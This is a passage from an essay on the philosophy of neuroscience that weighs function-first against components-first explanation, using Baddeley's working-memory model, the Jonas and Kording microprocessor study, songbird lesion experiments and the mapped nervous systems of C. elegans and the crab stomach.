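Alan Baddeley's diagram of working memory is a well-known functional analysis. Working memory holds information for a short time while a person uses it, and the diagram divides it into four boxes:

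- The phonological loop holds words and other sounds, and keeps them fresh by silent repetition.
- The visuospatial sketchpad holds images and positions.
- The episodic buffer combines information from different sources into a single scene or event.
- The central executive directs attention and decides what the other three should work on.

Someone who hears a telephone number and mutters it on the way to the phone is using the loop. The diagram does not show where in the brain any of this happens.

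Craver objects that anyone can draw boxes and arrows. A diagram may describe how a person could remember a number without describing how people actually do it, and labeling a box can hide the fact that nobody knows what happens inside it. The same objection can be raised against the central executive, because "directs attention" names a job without explaining how it is done.

Weiskopf answers that evidence can separate a good analysis from a merely possible one, even if nobody mentions neurons. Cummins himself required independent evidence for each simpler capacity. If someone explains a child's ability to divide by the ability to multiply, there should be evidence that the child can multiply, apart from the fact that the child can divide. The phonological loop meets this requirement fairly well, and much better than the hunger-cells that Lewes complained about. People remember fewer long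 words than short ones, as expected if they remember words by repeating them, and with printed words this difference largely disappears if they must say "the, the, the" while they read.

### Money, jade and memory

Another philosopher, Jerry Fodor, gave a reason in 1974 for thinking that psychology could never be replaced by a science of neurons. The argument is known as multiple realisation, and it runs roughly like this:

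1. Economists have laws about money, but money can be coins, strings of shells or a signature on a cheque, which have nothing physical in common that would explain those laws.
2. Psychological states may also occur in systems with very different physical parts.
3. If so, a psychological category such as memory need not correspond to any single physical category.
4. Therefore, scientists may be unable to translate the laws of psychology into laws about neurons, and psychology can explain things in its own terms.

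The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Neuroscience* reports that many philosophers drew a stronger conclusion, that a detailed understanding of brains would not reveal the fundamental nature of mind. That may be true of minds in general, but Baddeley's diagram is about people, who all have brains. Even if a computer could have a phonological loop, a study of the brain might show that humans do not have one. So multiple realisation gives psychologists a reason to keep their own vocabulary, but evidence about neurons can still count against any particular diagram.

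Jaegwon Kim thought multiple realisation also causes trouble for psychology's generalisations. Rumana (2025), in *Revisiting the Mechanism Sketch Argument*, describes Kim's example of jade, a name for two different minerals, jadeite and nephrite. They share some properties, but someone who tests only jadeite cannot safely assume the results hold for nephrite. Similarly, if the same box in two diagrams stands for very different devices, a psychologist needs some reason to expect a finding about one to hold for the other. Rumana allows that some generalisations may hold anyway. This seems right, since coins and cheques both lose value during inflation.

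### Is the memory diagram a sketch?

In 2011 Gualtiero Piccinini and Carl Craver argued that psychologists have been describing mechanisms all along, but leaving out some of the details. In *Functional Analyses as Mechanism Sketches*, a post about the paper, Piccinini calls functional analyses "elliptical mechanistic explanations". On this view, Baddeley's diagram is like a sketch of a clock that shows that something turns the hands but not what. Once researchers fill in the neurons and their arrangement, the diagram becomes an ordinary mechanistic explanation.

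As Rumana reconstructs it, the argument rests on the idea that activities depend on the things that perform them. Repeating a telephone number, for example, requires something that repeats it, so a description of the repeating alone leaves out part of what the behaviour depends on.

Weiskopf, in *Modeling and the autonomy of psychology*, replies that calling a model a sketch implies that it lacks something it ought to have. Moving the boxes in Baddeley's diagram around the page wouldn't change its meaning, because the diagram doesn't represent where things are. Weiskopf compares it with the way physicists model water as a continuous fluid to explain waves and as particles to explain diffusion. The fluid model is not an incomplete version of the particle model.

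Piccinini answered in the comments that mechanistic models can leave out spatial detail too. Levy's account of the gates in the squid axon, for example, describes parts and what they do, but leaves out how they are arranged within a small patch of membrane because the gates act independently. Leaving out location therefore cannot distinguish a psychological model from a mechanistic one.

Some of the boxes in a psychological model might have no matching part in the brain. The phonological loop, for example, might have no neurons of its own and just be what the brain's hearing and speech systems do when a person repeats words silently. One commenter on Weiskopf's post argued that a box with no corresponding neural component would be suspect. Weiskopf thinks a box can be real even if it matches no distinct part of the brain. Weiskopf adds that if mechanists reply that a part may be scattered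 and irregular, almost anything will count as a part, and the claim that psychology describes mechanisms becomes trivial.

That is a good warning, but it also applies to psychologists. If no discovery about the brain could count against a box in their diagrams, it would be hard to say why the box was more than a label. Weiskopf avoids this problem by requiring that researchers can detect a component in several independent ways and intervene on it, and by allowing evidence from brain scans and lesions. Craver uses much the same tests for parts such as ion channels. So in practice, the two sides would want many of the same experiments before trusting a diagram.

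Some questions about memory do seem to have answers that don't refer to neurons. Baddeley's diagram does not show how people check whether a number is among those they are holding in mind, but Rumana discusses an experiment by Saul Sternberg that tested this. People saw a list of numbers, waited, and then said whether a test number had been on it. If they searched one number at a time and stopped when they found a match, each extra number on the list would add the time of a full check when the test number was absent, but only half that on average when it was present. Sternberg found no such difference and concluded that people check the whole list every time, even after they have found a match.

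The philosopher Lawrence Shapiro thinks this fully explains why people did not respond faster when there was a match. The explanation is informative but less secure than it looks. The psychologist James Townsend later showed that a system that checks all the numbers at once, and slows down as the list gets longer, can produce the same response times. Two functional analyses therefore fit the same behaviour, just as two circuits can both locate a sound. Evidence about neurons is one way to choose between the analyses, though better behavioural experiments might also work.

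Rumana thinks the dispute may depend on what a task is. In Sternberg's experiment, the question of whether 7 was on the list had a right answer regardless of what was happening in anyone's brain. A complete map of the neurons would show which answer a person was about to give, but would not by itself show that the answer was wrong. If tasks are independent of mechanisms in this way, and functional analyses have to refer to tasks, then a functional analysis contains something that a description of the mechanism does not. This is close to the reason for including a system's purpose in a functional characterisation.

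Barberis, in *Functional Analyses, Mechanistic Explanations, and Explanatory Tradeoffs*, separates three claims in Piccinini and Craver's work: that functional analyses and mechanistic explanations are explanations of the same kind, that functional analysis is a type of mechanistic explanation, and that functional analyses are unsatisfactory as they stand. The last claim is the most doubtful, because whether an account is satisfactory depends on the question. For someone who wants to know why long words are harder to remember, silent repetition is a satisfactory answer.

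Even if Piccinini and Craver are right, their argument doesn't support the components-first view. If a complete explanation needs both activities and the parts that perform them, a map of the parts alone is as incomplete as a diagram of the activities alone. An incomplete account can also be well supported, as Hodgkin and Huxley's account of the squid axon shows.

### Waiting for the wrong description

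Patricia Churchland's *Neurophilosophy* (1986) questioned an assumption that both sides have shared so far, that the boxes are at least roughly right. Psychology inherited many of its categories from everyday speech, and everyday categories are often wrong. People once classed the sun, lightning and fireflies with burning logs as kinds of fire. A careful description of what all fires do, finished before anyone studied the chemistry, would have treated several different processes as one.

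Churchland thought the same might be true of memory, belief or consciousness. If so, neuroscientists who wait for psychologists to finish describing the mind may be waiting for the wrong description. Churchland therefore defended the joint view, in which neither group waits for the other.

Memory provides some of the best evidence. In 1953 a surgeon removed part of both temporal lobes, including much of the hippocampus, from a patient known as H.M. to treat his epilepsy. Afterwards H.M. could hardly form new memories of events. But when the psychologist Brenda Milner had him trace a star while watching his hand in a mirror, he improved over several days without remembering that he had done it before. This showed that learning from experience, which had looked like one capacity, was at least two.

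Research on the brain clearly led psychologists to change a category here, but this case does not show that they could have discovered the change from neurons alone. The surgery separated the two kinds of memory, but psychologists needed a behavioural test to detect the separation, and they could do so without knowing how the missing tissue had worked.

Baddeley's diagram has also changed. He added the episodic buffer to the 1974 version in 2000, partly because some patients with severe amnesia could still repeat a long passage of prose immediately after hearing it, which was more than the loop could hold. A researcher who waited for the diagram to be finished before studying the neurons would have waited 26 years for this fourth box, and still could not have been sure it was the last.

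A defender of the function-first view can reasonably reply that researchers need only a good description of function, not a final one. But this weakens the view considerably, because a description that may change when researchers study the parts can't be a fixed standard for judging every explanation of them. Churchland's argument is also limited, because the possibility that a category is wrong is no reason to abandon it before there is a better one. Neuroscientists' own categories have often been wrong too, as when they classed cells as sensory or motor by their size.

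Piccinini reaches a similar position starting from mechanisms. The review *Neurocognitive Mechanisms* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews quotes his advice that anyone who proposes a computation to explain cognition should try to show how neurons might carry it out, as far as current neuroscience allows. Povich likewise argues that structure and function constrain each other, and rejects the idea that psychologists can build their models independently.

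### When the thing to explain changes

The philosophers William Bechtel and Robert Richardson made a related point about science in general in *Discovering Complexity* (1993). They describe how researchers divide a system into operations, try to locate the parts that perform them, and sometimes find in the process that they had the wrong idea of what they were trying to explain. Early geneticists, for instance, wanted to explain visible traits such as eye colour. When biochemists found that genes affect such traits through enzymes, the enzymes became a large part of what a theory of genes had to explain.

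Something similar happened with the nerve impulse. Hodgkin and Huxley noticed that the sodium conductance rises very steeply with voltage, multiplying by about 2.7 for every 4 millivolts. They concluded that something in the membrane must behave as if it carried a large charge, and that its movement should produce a tiny current. They did not detect this current, and thought it could hardly be more than a few per cent of the sodium current. Physiologists later detected it, and Craver reports that every present-day model of how channels sense voltage has to account for it, even though it seems to have no function in the cell.

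This is awkward for Craver's own requirement that a mechanistic explanation begin with an accurate and complete characterisation of the phenomenon, including what prevents it, how it behaves in unusual conditions, and its side-effects. It is reasonable to require accuracy at the start, but not completeness. In 1952 nobody could have listed that tiny current among the established facts about the impulse, because finding it took further work on the membrane.

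Measurements of the whole membrane's current also corrected the account of the parts, by ruling out the sodium carrier. The squid axon therefore supports the joint view, because the behaviour of the whole led to a revision of the mechanism and study of the parts led to a revision of the description. But it is a favourable case, since Hodgkin and Huxley already knew roughly what an impulse was for and could measure almost everything it did. Psychologists can't yet describe what the central executive does as exactly.

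## Neuroscience methods tried on a microprocessor

Nobody has records of a brain as complete as Hodgkin and Huxley's records of the squid axon. Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording took a computer chip that engineers already understand and studied it as if it were a brain, to find out how useful complete records would be. They got the idea from an essay about a broken radio.

### The biologist and the radio

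Yuri Lazebnik studied how cells kill themselves. Researchers were publishing about 10,000 papers a year on the subject, but they seemed to understand it less as the facts piled up. In *Can a biologist fix a radio?*, Lazebnik (2002) followed a mathematics teacher's advice to test a method on a problem whose answer is known. He asked how biologists would repair a broken transistor radio with about a hundred components if they knew only that it was a box that should play music.

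In Lazebnik's story, biologists buy a large supply of identical working radios, sort the parts by shape and colour, and remove them one at a time. They find that removing one wire stops the music. The wire leads to a long metal rod, which they name the Most Important Component. Then a student finds that some radios play without the rod but need a graphite object, which is named the Really Important Component. Supporters of each component argue until someone discovers a switch that determines which of the two the radio needs. An engineer would probably recognise the rod and the graphite object as aerials for different wavebands.

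These biologists could replace a visibly burnt part, but they would probably fail to fix a radio that was merely out of tune, because a badly tuned part looks the same as a well-tuned one and has the same connections.

Lazebnik blamed the language biologists use. Their diagrams use arrows to connect the protein under study to everything else, while an engineer's circuit diagram gives the value of each part, so a reader can calculate what the circuit will do. His diagnosis differs from the function-first view, because the biologists in the story know what a radio is for and it hardly helps them. The story is also a thought experiment, so Lazebnik could make the biologists fail however he chose.

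### A chip in place of an animal

The MOS 6502 chip, released in 1975, powered early home computers and, in a nearly identical version, an Atari games console. A group called Visual6502 dissolved the chip's casing in hot acid, photographed the inside and worked out how its 3,510 transistors connect. Each transistor is a switch, with the voltage at one terminal controlling whether current can flow between the other two. The group also wrote a simulator that computes the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire.

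In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) used this simulation to run ten seconds each of Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, and treated each game as a behaviour. The simulator was too slow for anyone to play the games, so the chip only started them up.

Engineers know that the chip repeats a short cycle:

1. It fetches an instruction from memory.
2. A decoder turns the instruction into signals that switch other parts of the chip on or off.
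3. Those parts carry the instruction out. For example, the arithmetic unit might add two numbers held in registers, which are small stores for one number each.
4. The result goes into a register or back to memory.

A game is a long list of such instructions, stored outside the chip. Jonas and Kording wanted to know whether the standard methods of neuroscience would lead to anything like this account.

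### What the recordings gave

They began with the wiring. Their earlier *Automatic discovery of cell types and microcircuitry from neural connectomics* (2014) presented a program that sorts cells into types by their positions and connections, and tested it on the part of the chip that holds three of the registers. The types of transistor it found included one that holds a value from one clock tick to the next, two that mostly turn "on" signals into "off" signals and the reverse, and one that controls when the registers exchange numbers with the rest of the chip.

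Engineers recognise all these types, and in 2014 Jonas and Kording presented the result as a success. In 2017 they called the same result "superficially impressive" and said it left them nowhere near understanding the processor. Both verdicts are fair, since sorting parts is easier than explaining how they compute. But Jonas and Kording needed the engineers' schematics to say what each type was for.

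Jonas and Kording next plotted tuning curves for single transistors. A neuron's tuning curve shows how its firing rate varies with some feature of the world, such as the brightness of a light. For transistors, they counted each switch from off to on as a firing and compared the rate with the brightness of the most recently displayed pixel. A small number of transistors were strongly tuned to brightness, but none of the five they illustrate is directly involved in setting a pixel's brightness. They suspect that the tuning reflects differences between stages of the game.

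They then looked for patterns of joint activity among 64 transistors during the first tenth of a second of Space Invaders. Most pairs were very weakly correlated, which suggested that the transistors were independent, but predictions based on independence failed badly for patterns across many transistors. Neuroscientists have found the same two results in nerve cells, and often hope that they will reveal how the cells interact.

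Binary addition can produce a similar combination. When a circuit adds two binary digits, the last digit of the sum is 1 if exactly one input is 1 and 0 otherwise. If the inputs are random, no two of these three digits are correlated, but any two determine the third.

Averaging activity over small regions of the chip gave rhythms that looked much like brain waves. The rhythms were by-products of the computation and were little help in working out how information moved through the chip.

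Jonas and Kording used these averages to look for influence between regions, with a method called Granger causality. It tests whether the past of one signal helps to predict another signal better than that other signal's own past does. The results were mixed:

| Result | What engineers know |
|---|---|
| The decoder influences the status bits, which record facts such as whether the last result was zero | True |
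| The registers influence the accumulator, which holds the results of arithmetic | True |
| In Pitfall, the accumulator does not influence the registers | False |
| In Donkey Kong, one part of the decoder communicates with another | Misleading, because the parts decode independently |

Jonas and Kording got even their correct results partly because they recorded from regions that engineers had already identified, which brain researchers often cannot do.

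The last method, dimensionality reduction, described the activity of each of the 3,510 transistors as a mixture of a few shared patterns. Jonas and Kording chose six patterns because six gave the most easily interpreted results, and compared them with 25 signals whose purpose they knew. Two patterns matched the two phases of the chip's clock. Another matched the signal that switches the chip between reading memory and writing to it.

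Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain* reported that the two researchers had discovered "almost nothing". That is a little harsh, because the clock and the read-write signal are real and important features of the machine. But a researcher without the list of 25 signals would have had no easy way to tell what any of the six patterns meant.

### Why there is no Donkey Kong transistor

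For the lesions, Jonas and Kording disabled each transistor in turn and checked whether each game got as far as drawing its first picture.

| Games that failed to start | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| None | 1,565 |
| One | 186 |
| Two | 200 |
| All three | 1,560 |

(The numbers add up to 3,511, one more than the chip has, so one of them must be slightly wrong.)

The 186 transistors that stopped a single game are the tempting ones. Someone might reason about one of them like this:

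1. When this transistor is disabled, Donkey Kong does not start.
2. When it is disabled, Space Invaders and Pitfall still start.
3. Therefore, the transistor's function is to run Donkey Kong.

Both premises can be true, but the conclusion is false. The chip came out six years before the game, so none of its transistors could have been designed for Donkey Kong. The transistor does some small general job, such as helping to add, whatever game is running.

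If disabling a transistor makes the adder always carry a 1 into the column worth 16, the chip will still add 9 and 8 correctly, because that sum needs the carry anyway. But it will get 23 for 3 + 4. If Donkey Kong adds 3 and 4 to work out where to find its next instruction, it will crash. Pitfall may start normally because it doesn't do such a sum before showing its first picture, or because it uses the wrong answer only for something harmless, such as the score. A fourth game might crash too, and then the label "Donkey Kong transistor" would no longer fit.

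The same caution applies to the 1,565 transistors that seemed dispensable. Jonas and Kording disabled a transistor by forcing it to stay on, so a transistor that would have been on at every important moment anyway would seem to do nothing. Others may matter only after the first picture, when the test was over.

Jonas and Kording think they would have learned more from lesions if they could have made the chip repeat a single operation. If the chip only added, damage that made its answers wrong would indicate where the adder is. That seems right, but the experimenter would first have to suspect that the chip adds.

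### Silencing and lesions in a songbird

Researchers draw similar conclusions from lesions in animals, where the result can also depend on how long they wait after the lesion. In *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations*, Otchy, Wolff and colleagues (2015) studied the courtship song of zebra finches. The brain region HVC controls the song's timing, and another region, Nif, excites HVC's neurons.

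Otchy and colleagues injected a drug that silences neurons into the Nif of five birds. The birds typically sang within 20 minutes, but their song had degraded into something like the babbling of young finches. In five other birds, the researchers destroyed Nif. These birds began to sing again two days later, and their songs were much the same as before. Taken alone, the silencing would suggest that Nif helps to compose the song, while the lesions would suggest that it has no role in singing.

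Otchy and colleagues destroyed Nif on one side of the brain while recording from HVC. The lesion was nearly complete in four birds. HVC's activity dropped at once, and some of the first songs were badly degraded. The songs were back to normal by the second day, and HVC's pattern of activity during song was back to normal by the third. The researchers concluded that the sudden loss of input had disrupted HVC, which then adjusted. In a computer model, HVC recovered in a similar way if its neurons became easier to excite, though the researchers could not rule out other mechanisms.

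A region is *permissive* for a behaviour if suddenly silencing it disrupts the behaviour, even though it supplies no essential information for it. A region is *instructive* if it supplies information or computation that the behaviour cannot get elsewhere. The songbird brain region Nif appears to be permissive for adult song, but it is instructive when a young bird learns to imitate song, so it would also be wrong to say that Nif does nothing.

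The same thing happened with rats that had learned to press a lever twice, 700 milliseconds apart. One rat did badly while the researchers silenced part of its motor cortex, but ten days after they destroyed that part, it performed as well as ever.

In *Holistic Motor Control of Zebra Finch Song Syllable Sequences*, researchers used brief pulses of light to disturb the endings of Nif's fibres in HVC while four birds were singing, and found no measurable change in the song. The experiment was small and the disturbance much briefer than in the earlier experiment, so the two results don't contradict each other, but the new one shows that "silencing Nif disrupts song" is too simple.

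Permanent lesions can mislead for another reason. *Methods matter* describes two regions of the primate brain that can each start rapid eye movements. Destroying one causes only a temporary impairment because the other can take over, but the impairment lasts if both are destroyed. Someone who destroyed them one at a time, in different animals, might conclude that neither is involved. *Dissociating instructive from permissive roles of brain circuits* accepts that both kinds of experiment can lead to mistakes, and proposes a three-stage approach that uses light to control exactly when a region is inactive.

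Lesions can still be useful. Otchy and colleagues explained the finches' recovery partly by making more lesions, but they could do so because earlier researchers had worked out what HVC does for song. Otchy's team had no comparable account of the circuit behind the rats' skill and could not trace the rats' recovery in the same way.

### Is a chip too unlike a brain?

When Jonas presented the chip study at a workshop at MIT, some neuroscientists said they had thought of the idea ten years earlier. Others said he was attacking a straw man. Sejnowski told Science News that the comparison was "provocative, but misleading." A small team designed the 6502, while brains evolved over millions of years to do particular things well. Brains also have spare circuits that can take over when others fail. A chip's programs are separate from its wiring, but in the brain "the software is the hardware".

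Jonas and Kording reply that many of the differences between the chip and a brain should make the chip easier to understand. It has one kind of transistor, it behaves the same way every time, and an experimenter can measure and change everything in it. They see little reason to expect the methods to work better on brains.

The point about software is harder to answer, because what makes Donkey Kong different from Pitfall is in memory outside the processor, and Jonas and Kording looked for it by lesioning the processor itself. When a finch learns a song, its synapses change. A sufficiently detailed study of its wiring might find some trace of the song, so some methods could work better on brains than on chips. NeuWrite West's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* adds that losing neurons tends to change behaviour subtly, while a damaged chip either runs or crashes. This contrast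 is partly a result of the test, since Jonas and Kording recorded only whether a picture appeared.

Despite these differences, the chip results cast doubt on the usual interpretations of brain data, because the argument only requires the chip to resemble a brain in the data it produces. The chip produced tuning curves, weak correlations and rhythms that looked like those from brains, and the obvious readings of them were wrong. A neuroscientist who finds the same patterns in a brain therefore needs some further reason to believe the obvious reading.

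Critics say the microprocessor study attacks a straw man, because good neuroscientists don't apply methods blindly and wait for an explanation to appear. They design experiments to test hypotheses, as the anatomists did when they tested Jeffress's proposal in barn owls. Jonas more or less agrees. He told Science News that the results should caution people against collecting big datasets without theories to guide the experiments. The objection therefore works for neuroscientists who start with a hypothesis, but not for projects that expect a theory to emerge from more data.

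Three games are also a narrow range of behaviour, especially if the chip only starts them up. Jonas and Kording admit that this left many of the chip's operations out of the data. They could have written simpler programs to isolate one operation at a time, but chose not to because nobody can do that to an animal. This seems too strict, since experimenters can show a monkey a single bar of light and nothing else. Similarly simple programs might have made the chip easier to understand.

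SelfAwarePatterns' *Could a neuroscientist understand a microprocessor?* (2017) makes the milder complaint that Jonas and Kording treat understanding as all or nothing. Limited understanding can be useful, as Lazebnik's burnt component shows. But Jonas and Kording were asking whether the methods could explain how the chip computes, and a list of essential transistors does little to answer that question.

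### Does function have to come first?

A magazine article, Pocket's *how brain scientists forgot that brains have owners*, presents the study as a beautiful illustration of Marr's remark about feathers and flight. The study fits Marr's view that describing hardware does not explain what it computes. But it does not show that function must be understood first, because nobody gave the same data to two teams, only one of which had a description of the chip's function.

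Jonas and Kording also name three things that would have helped: experiments that separate one computation from the rest, better theories, and better ways of analysing data. Only better theories are clearly about function. Their example is that they could have looked for an adder if they had known that processors contain them, but that is a guess about one part and falls well short of characterising the whole.

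The games also show that researchers can choose the wrong description of function. A careful account of Donkey Kong would describe barrels and ladders, but researchers would find neither in the chip. The useful description is that the chip carries out instructions. To get from the games to that description, a researcher would need to know that a machine can be general-purpose, or discover it by studying the machine.

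The case counts against the components-first view, since even perfect records of the parts did not lead to an explanation, but how much it counts is less clear. Jonas and Kording already knew how the chip worked, and they judged their own failure. They never believed that some transistors were specific to Donkey Kong, and they did not try every method or use their results to predict how the chip would run a fourth game. A determined team that had never heard of a processor might have done better with the same data, or might have accepted the mistaken conclusion about Donkey Kong.

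People who already knew what a processor is have learned a good deal from the same map of transistors. An instruction for the 6502 begins with a code from 0 to 255, but the manufacturer documented only 151 of these codes. Programmers had found that some of the others also had effects. Steil's talk *Reverse Engineering the MOS 6502 CPU*, given soon after Visual6502 reconstructed the chip, includes these "illegal" codes among the subjects on which the reconstruction gave new insights. Some of them trigger parts of two ordinary instructions at once, so the same number goes into two registers. NESdev's *Visual6502wiki/MOS 6502* now links to a table of all 256 codes.

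These enthusiasts began with a good description of the chip's function and used the parts to extend it, which is the kind of two-way correction the joint view predicts. Their work also shows that the map contained much information that Jonas and Kording's methods did not extract.

*A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit* (2021) calls for a formal definition of what it means to reverse engineer a circuit, in response to both the radio and chip examples. Such a definition would help because "a satisfying understanding" is hard to measure, but researchers would still have to come up with the hypothesis.

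### From the chip to language models

*The Giant Hippocampus* (Seol, 2026) extends the argument to language models. GPT-3, released in 2020, has 175 billion adjustable numbers, about 50 million times as many as the chip has transistors. Seol argues that if complete knowledge of the chip does not explain it, complete knowledge of something so much larger will not either. On this view, researchers lack a prior theory of which structures do which jobs.

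Seol offers an analogy, not a new experiment, and overstates the chip study in one place. Seol says that Granger causality never recovered the chip's functional blocks, but Jonas and Kording started from known blocks and used the method only to study how they influence one another. Seol also describes interpretability tools as correlation maps, but one of the tools Seol lists, activation patching, is an intervention. It replaces part of a network's activity with activity from another run and checks whether the output changes. Of the methods in the chip study, it is most similar to lesioning and has the same problems.

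*Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) points out that linear probes, simple classifiers trained to read some property from a network's activations, are essentially the same as a method for reading brain scans. The chip's tuned transistors suggest how a probe could mislead, because their activity carried information about the screen's brightness even though setting it was not their function.

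## The worm and the crab: what a known wiring diagram leaves undetermined

The objection that a chip is too unlike a brain doesn't apply to the worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* or to the small group of neurons that drives a crab's stomach. Lewes's complaint about imaginary anatomy doesn't apply either, because researchers have observed the connections in both.

### Three hundred and two neurons

In the 1960s the biologist Sydney Brenner wanted an animal with interesting behaviour and a nervous system small enough to map completely. *The beginning of connectomics* (Emmons, 2015) recounts that he thought the fruit fly too complex, though others have since mapped its brain. He chose *C. elegans*, a transparent worm about a millimetre long, and the project took 15 years. A technician, Nichol Thomson, cut worms into slices about 50 millionths of a millimetre thick and photographed them through an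 electron microscope. John White and Eileen Southgate then followed each nerve fibre from print to print, marking it with coloured ink.

In *The Structure of the Nervous System of the Nematode Caenorhabditis elegans*, White, Southgate and colleagues (1986) described 302 neurons. They counted about 5,000 chemical synapses, 2,000 junctions between neurons and muscles, and 600 gap junctions, where current can pass directly from one cell to another. Such a map of neurons and their connections is now called a connectome.

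White and colleagues combined several worms to make the map, and for one stretch of the body they had to use a male, although the map is of the hermaphrodite. *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network* reports that a major gap remained in the nerve cord along the belly. It also criticises earlier attempts to assemble the whole diagram for assuming, without justification, that a few traced neurons were typical of others. The tracing itself was excellent, though, and researchers who later made the neurons of living worms glow found a single error in it.

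### What the wiring explained

The map was most useful for explaining movement. A worm crawls by bending its body in waves, and the shapes and connections of the motor neurons suggested how they produce these waves. One set seemed suited to crawling forwards and another to crawling backwards. A third set appeared to relax the muscles on one side of the body when those on the other side contract.

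Researchers tested these suggestions by killing particular neurons with a laser, and the worms lost the expected kind of movement. White and colleagues also described a mutant in which the relaxing neurons were disorganised. If those neurons work as their wiring suggests, a tap on the head should make such a worm contract both sides at once. The tap had this effect, and the worm shortened instead of backing away.

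The clearest success was the response to a gentle touch. Chalfie, Sulston and colleagues (1985), in *The neural circuit for touch sensitivity in Caenorhabditis elegans*, traced it through six touch receptors, five pairs of intermediate neurons and 69 motor neurons. In outline, it works like this:

1. An experimenter strokes the worm near the head with an eyebrow hair.
2. Touch receptors under the skin there excite the intermediate neurons for backward movement.
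3. Those neurons drive the motor neurons for backward movement, and the worm retreats.
4. A stroke near the tail does the reverse, through other receptors and the intermediate neurons for forward movement.

Later work has supported this circuit. According to *Interlocked transcription factor feedback loops maintain and restore touch sensation*, three different methods have shown that the response to touch at the tail requires PVC, a pair of intermediate neurons.

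This result supports studying components, since the anatomy suggested which cells to test and the tests could have failed. But the researchers also knew that the worm moves away from whatever touches it. Without that simple and correct description of the behaviour, they would not have known what to look for after killing a cell.

### Where the wiring was not enough

Most of the worm's other behaviour depends on a dense ring of nerve fibres around its throat. Emmons reports that no clear circuits were apparent there. The neurons have so many connections that almost any neuron is linked to almost any other in a few steps. Finding a path from a smell receptor to a muscle is therefore poor evidence that the worm uses that path when it follows a smell. The electron micrographs also do not show whether a synapse excites or inhibits.

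White and colleagues admitted to an "almost irresistible desire to speculate" about function, but they mostly resisted it, and they were right to. For example, laser experiments had shown that the pair of HSN neurons is essential for laying eggs, but the map showed hardly any connections that could control when these neurons act. White and colleagues suggested that a chemical released elsewhere in the body might provide the signal.

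Researchers also needed better descriptions of behaviour. A worm finds food partly by turning more often when conditions get worse and making longer runs when they improve. The timing of any one turn looks random. Someone who assumed that the worm simply steers towards food would look for a circuit that does a different job. Brenner had told a younger colleague that he did not think worms learned or remembered anything, but they do. For instance, they return to the temperature at which they last found food. This gives the function-first view some support, though the ring was hard to interpret because of the network's complexity as well as ignorance of behaviour.

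### Signals outside the wires

Neurons can influence one another without wires. Some release neuropeptides, small proteins that drift through the surrounding fluid to other cells. White and colleagues warned in 1986 that electron micrographs might not reveal such signals. Brenner liked to answer sceptics by saying "There are no other wires, we know *all* the wires!", but even a complete list of wires would leave these signals out.

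Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, measured how signals spread between neurons. They used worms whose neurons could be activated with light and glowed more brightly when active. Every 30 seconds they activated one neuron in the head and recorded the activity of the others. Across 113 worms, they measured 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two-thirds of all possible pairs in the head. In 1,310 of these pairs, or 6%, activating the first neuron changed the activity of the second reliably enough to pass a strict statistical test.

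Many pairs of neurons that the map shows as directly connected passed an equally strict test for having no such effect. A synapse may be weak or work only in some conditions, so the result does not quite contradict the map, but it shows that a mapped connection is an unreliable guide to whether a signal gets through.

A signal can also take an indirect route, so Randi and colleagues simulated its spread along every path on the map. Pairs with a large simulated response tended to have larger measured responses, but guessing the average response for every pair would have been more accurate overall than the simulation. They then fitted the strengths and signs of the connections to the measurements, without adding any connections. The match improved but remained poor.

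Part of the explanation is signalling outside the synapses. Randi and colleagues repeated the measurements in 18 mutant worms that have trouble releasing neuropeptides and some other chemicals outside the synapses. The mutants' signals fitted the map somewhat better. In normal worms, activating the neuron RID produced strong responses in three types of neuron that it does not directly connect to, but in the mutants those responses were weak or absent. All three types have receptors for neuropeptides that RID makes. A wider search found 53 pairs of neurons that seem to communicate only outside the synapses, and some of these signals took less than a second.

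The worms were held still, and genetic modifications had slowed their crawling to a fifth of the normal speed or less. The simulation also relied on assumptions about how neurons behave, some of which may be wrong. But these problems don't easily explain why RID's signals weakened in the mutants. The measured signals also predicted the spontaneous activity of other worms better than the wiring did, although the best prediction came after Randi and colleagues had picked the six neurons that worked best as a starting point.

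*The neuropeptidergic connectome of C. elegans* (Ripoll-Sánchez, Watteyne and colleagues, 2023) has since added a map of the neuropeptide network. Both maps help fill gaps in the wiring diagram by adding facts about the parts, but neither describes what the signals are for.

### Worms in a computer

Simulations of the worm face the same gap. In a simulation called *Neural Interactome*, researchers removed a pair of neurons that help with backward movement and then imitated a touch on the tail. The pattern of activity for forward crawling survived, as it had in Chalfie and colleagues' laser experiments. The *Master Reference List* of OpenWorm, an open project to build a complete digital worm, also includes the touch circuit as a check on the project's models. These checks are sensible but fairly easy, because touch is the behaviour for which the wiring was most informative and the modellers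 knew the right answers beforehand.

More recent models use the measured signals as well. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* models only a core group of neurons that control forward and backward movement. It compares the effects of stimulating these simulated neurons one at a time with the results of Randi and colleagues. Without stimulation, the simulated neurons settled into a state that favours forward movement, a bias that other researchers had also found.

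*Causal-fate dynamics of unrealized influence* (2026) combines a model based on the wiring with 23,180 measured pairs from the atlas. The model is meant to reproduce these measurements, which are also used to fit the rule for interpreting its output. This is a legitimate approach, but a good match would not show that the signals could be predicted from the wiring alone. Forty years after the map, modellers of the smallest well-mapped nervous system still need to measure what its connections do.

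### The crab's stomach

In crabs and lobsters, a cluster of about 30 neurons called the stomatogastric ganglion controls the muscles of the stomach. These neurons are large enough to record from with electrodes, so physiologists know both how they connect and what they do. One of their rhythms, the pyloric rhythm, helps to filter food and repeats about every second and a half in lobsters. It involves three groups of neurons:

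- The pacemaker group has one neuron that fires in bursts by itself and two PD neurons that fire along with it.
- A single LP neuron fires next.
- Five to eight PY neurons fire last.

Every synapse in the basic circuit is inhibitory, but its neurons can rebound from inhibition. The pacemaker group silences the LP and PY neurons while it fires, and when it stops, they recover and fire bursts of their own. LP recovers first because it receives mostly fast inhibition, which soon wears off, while PY receives more of a slow kind. Then the pacemaker group fires again.

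This looks like an ideal case for the function-first view, because researchers can describe the rhythm in numbers and draw the circuit that produces it. One might expect little to remain unknown except the exact strength of each connection, and only a narrow range of strengths to work.

### Twenty million circuits

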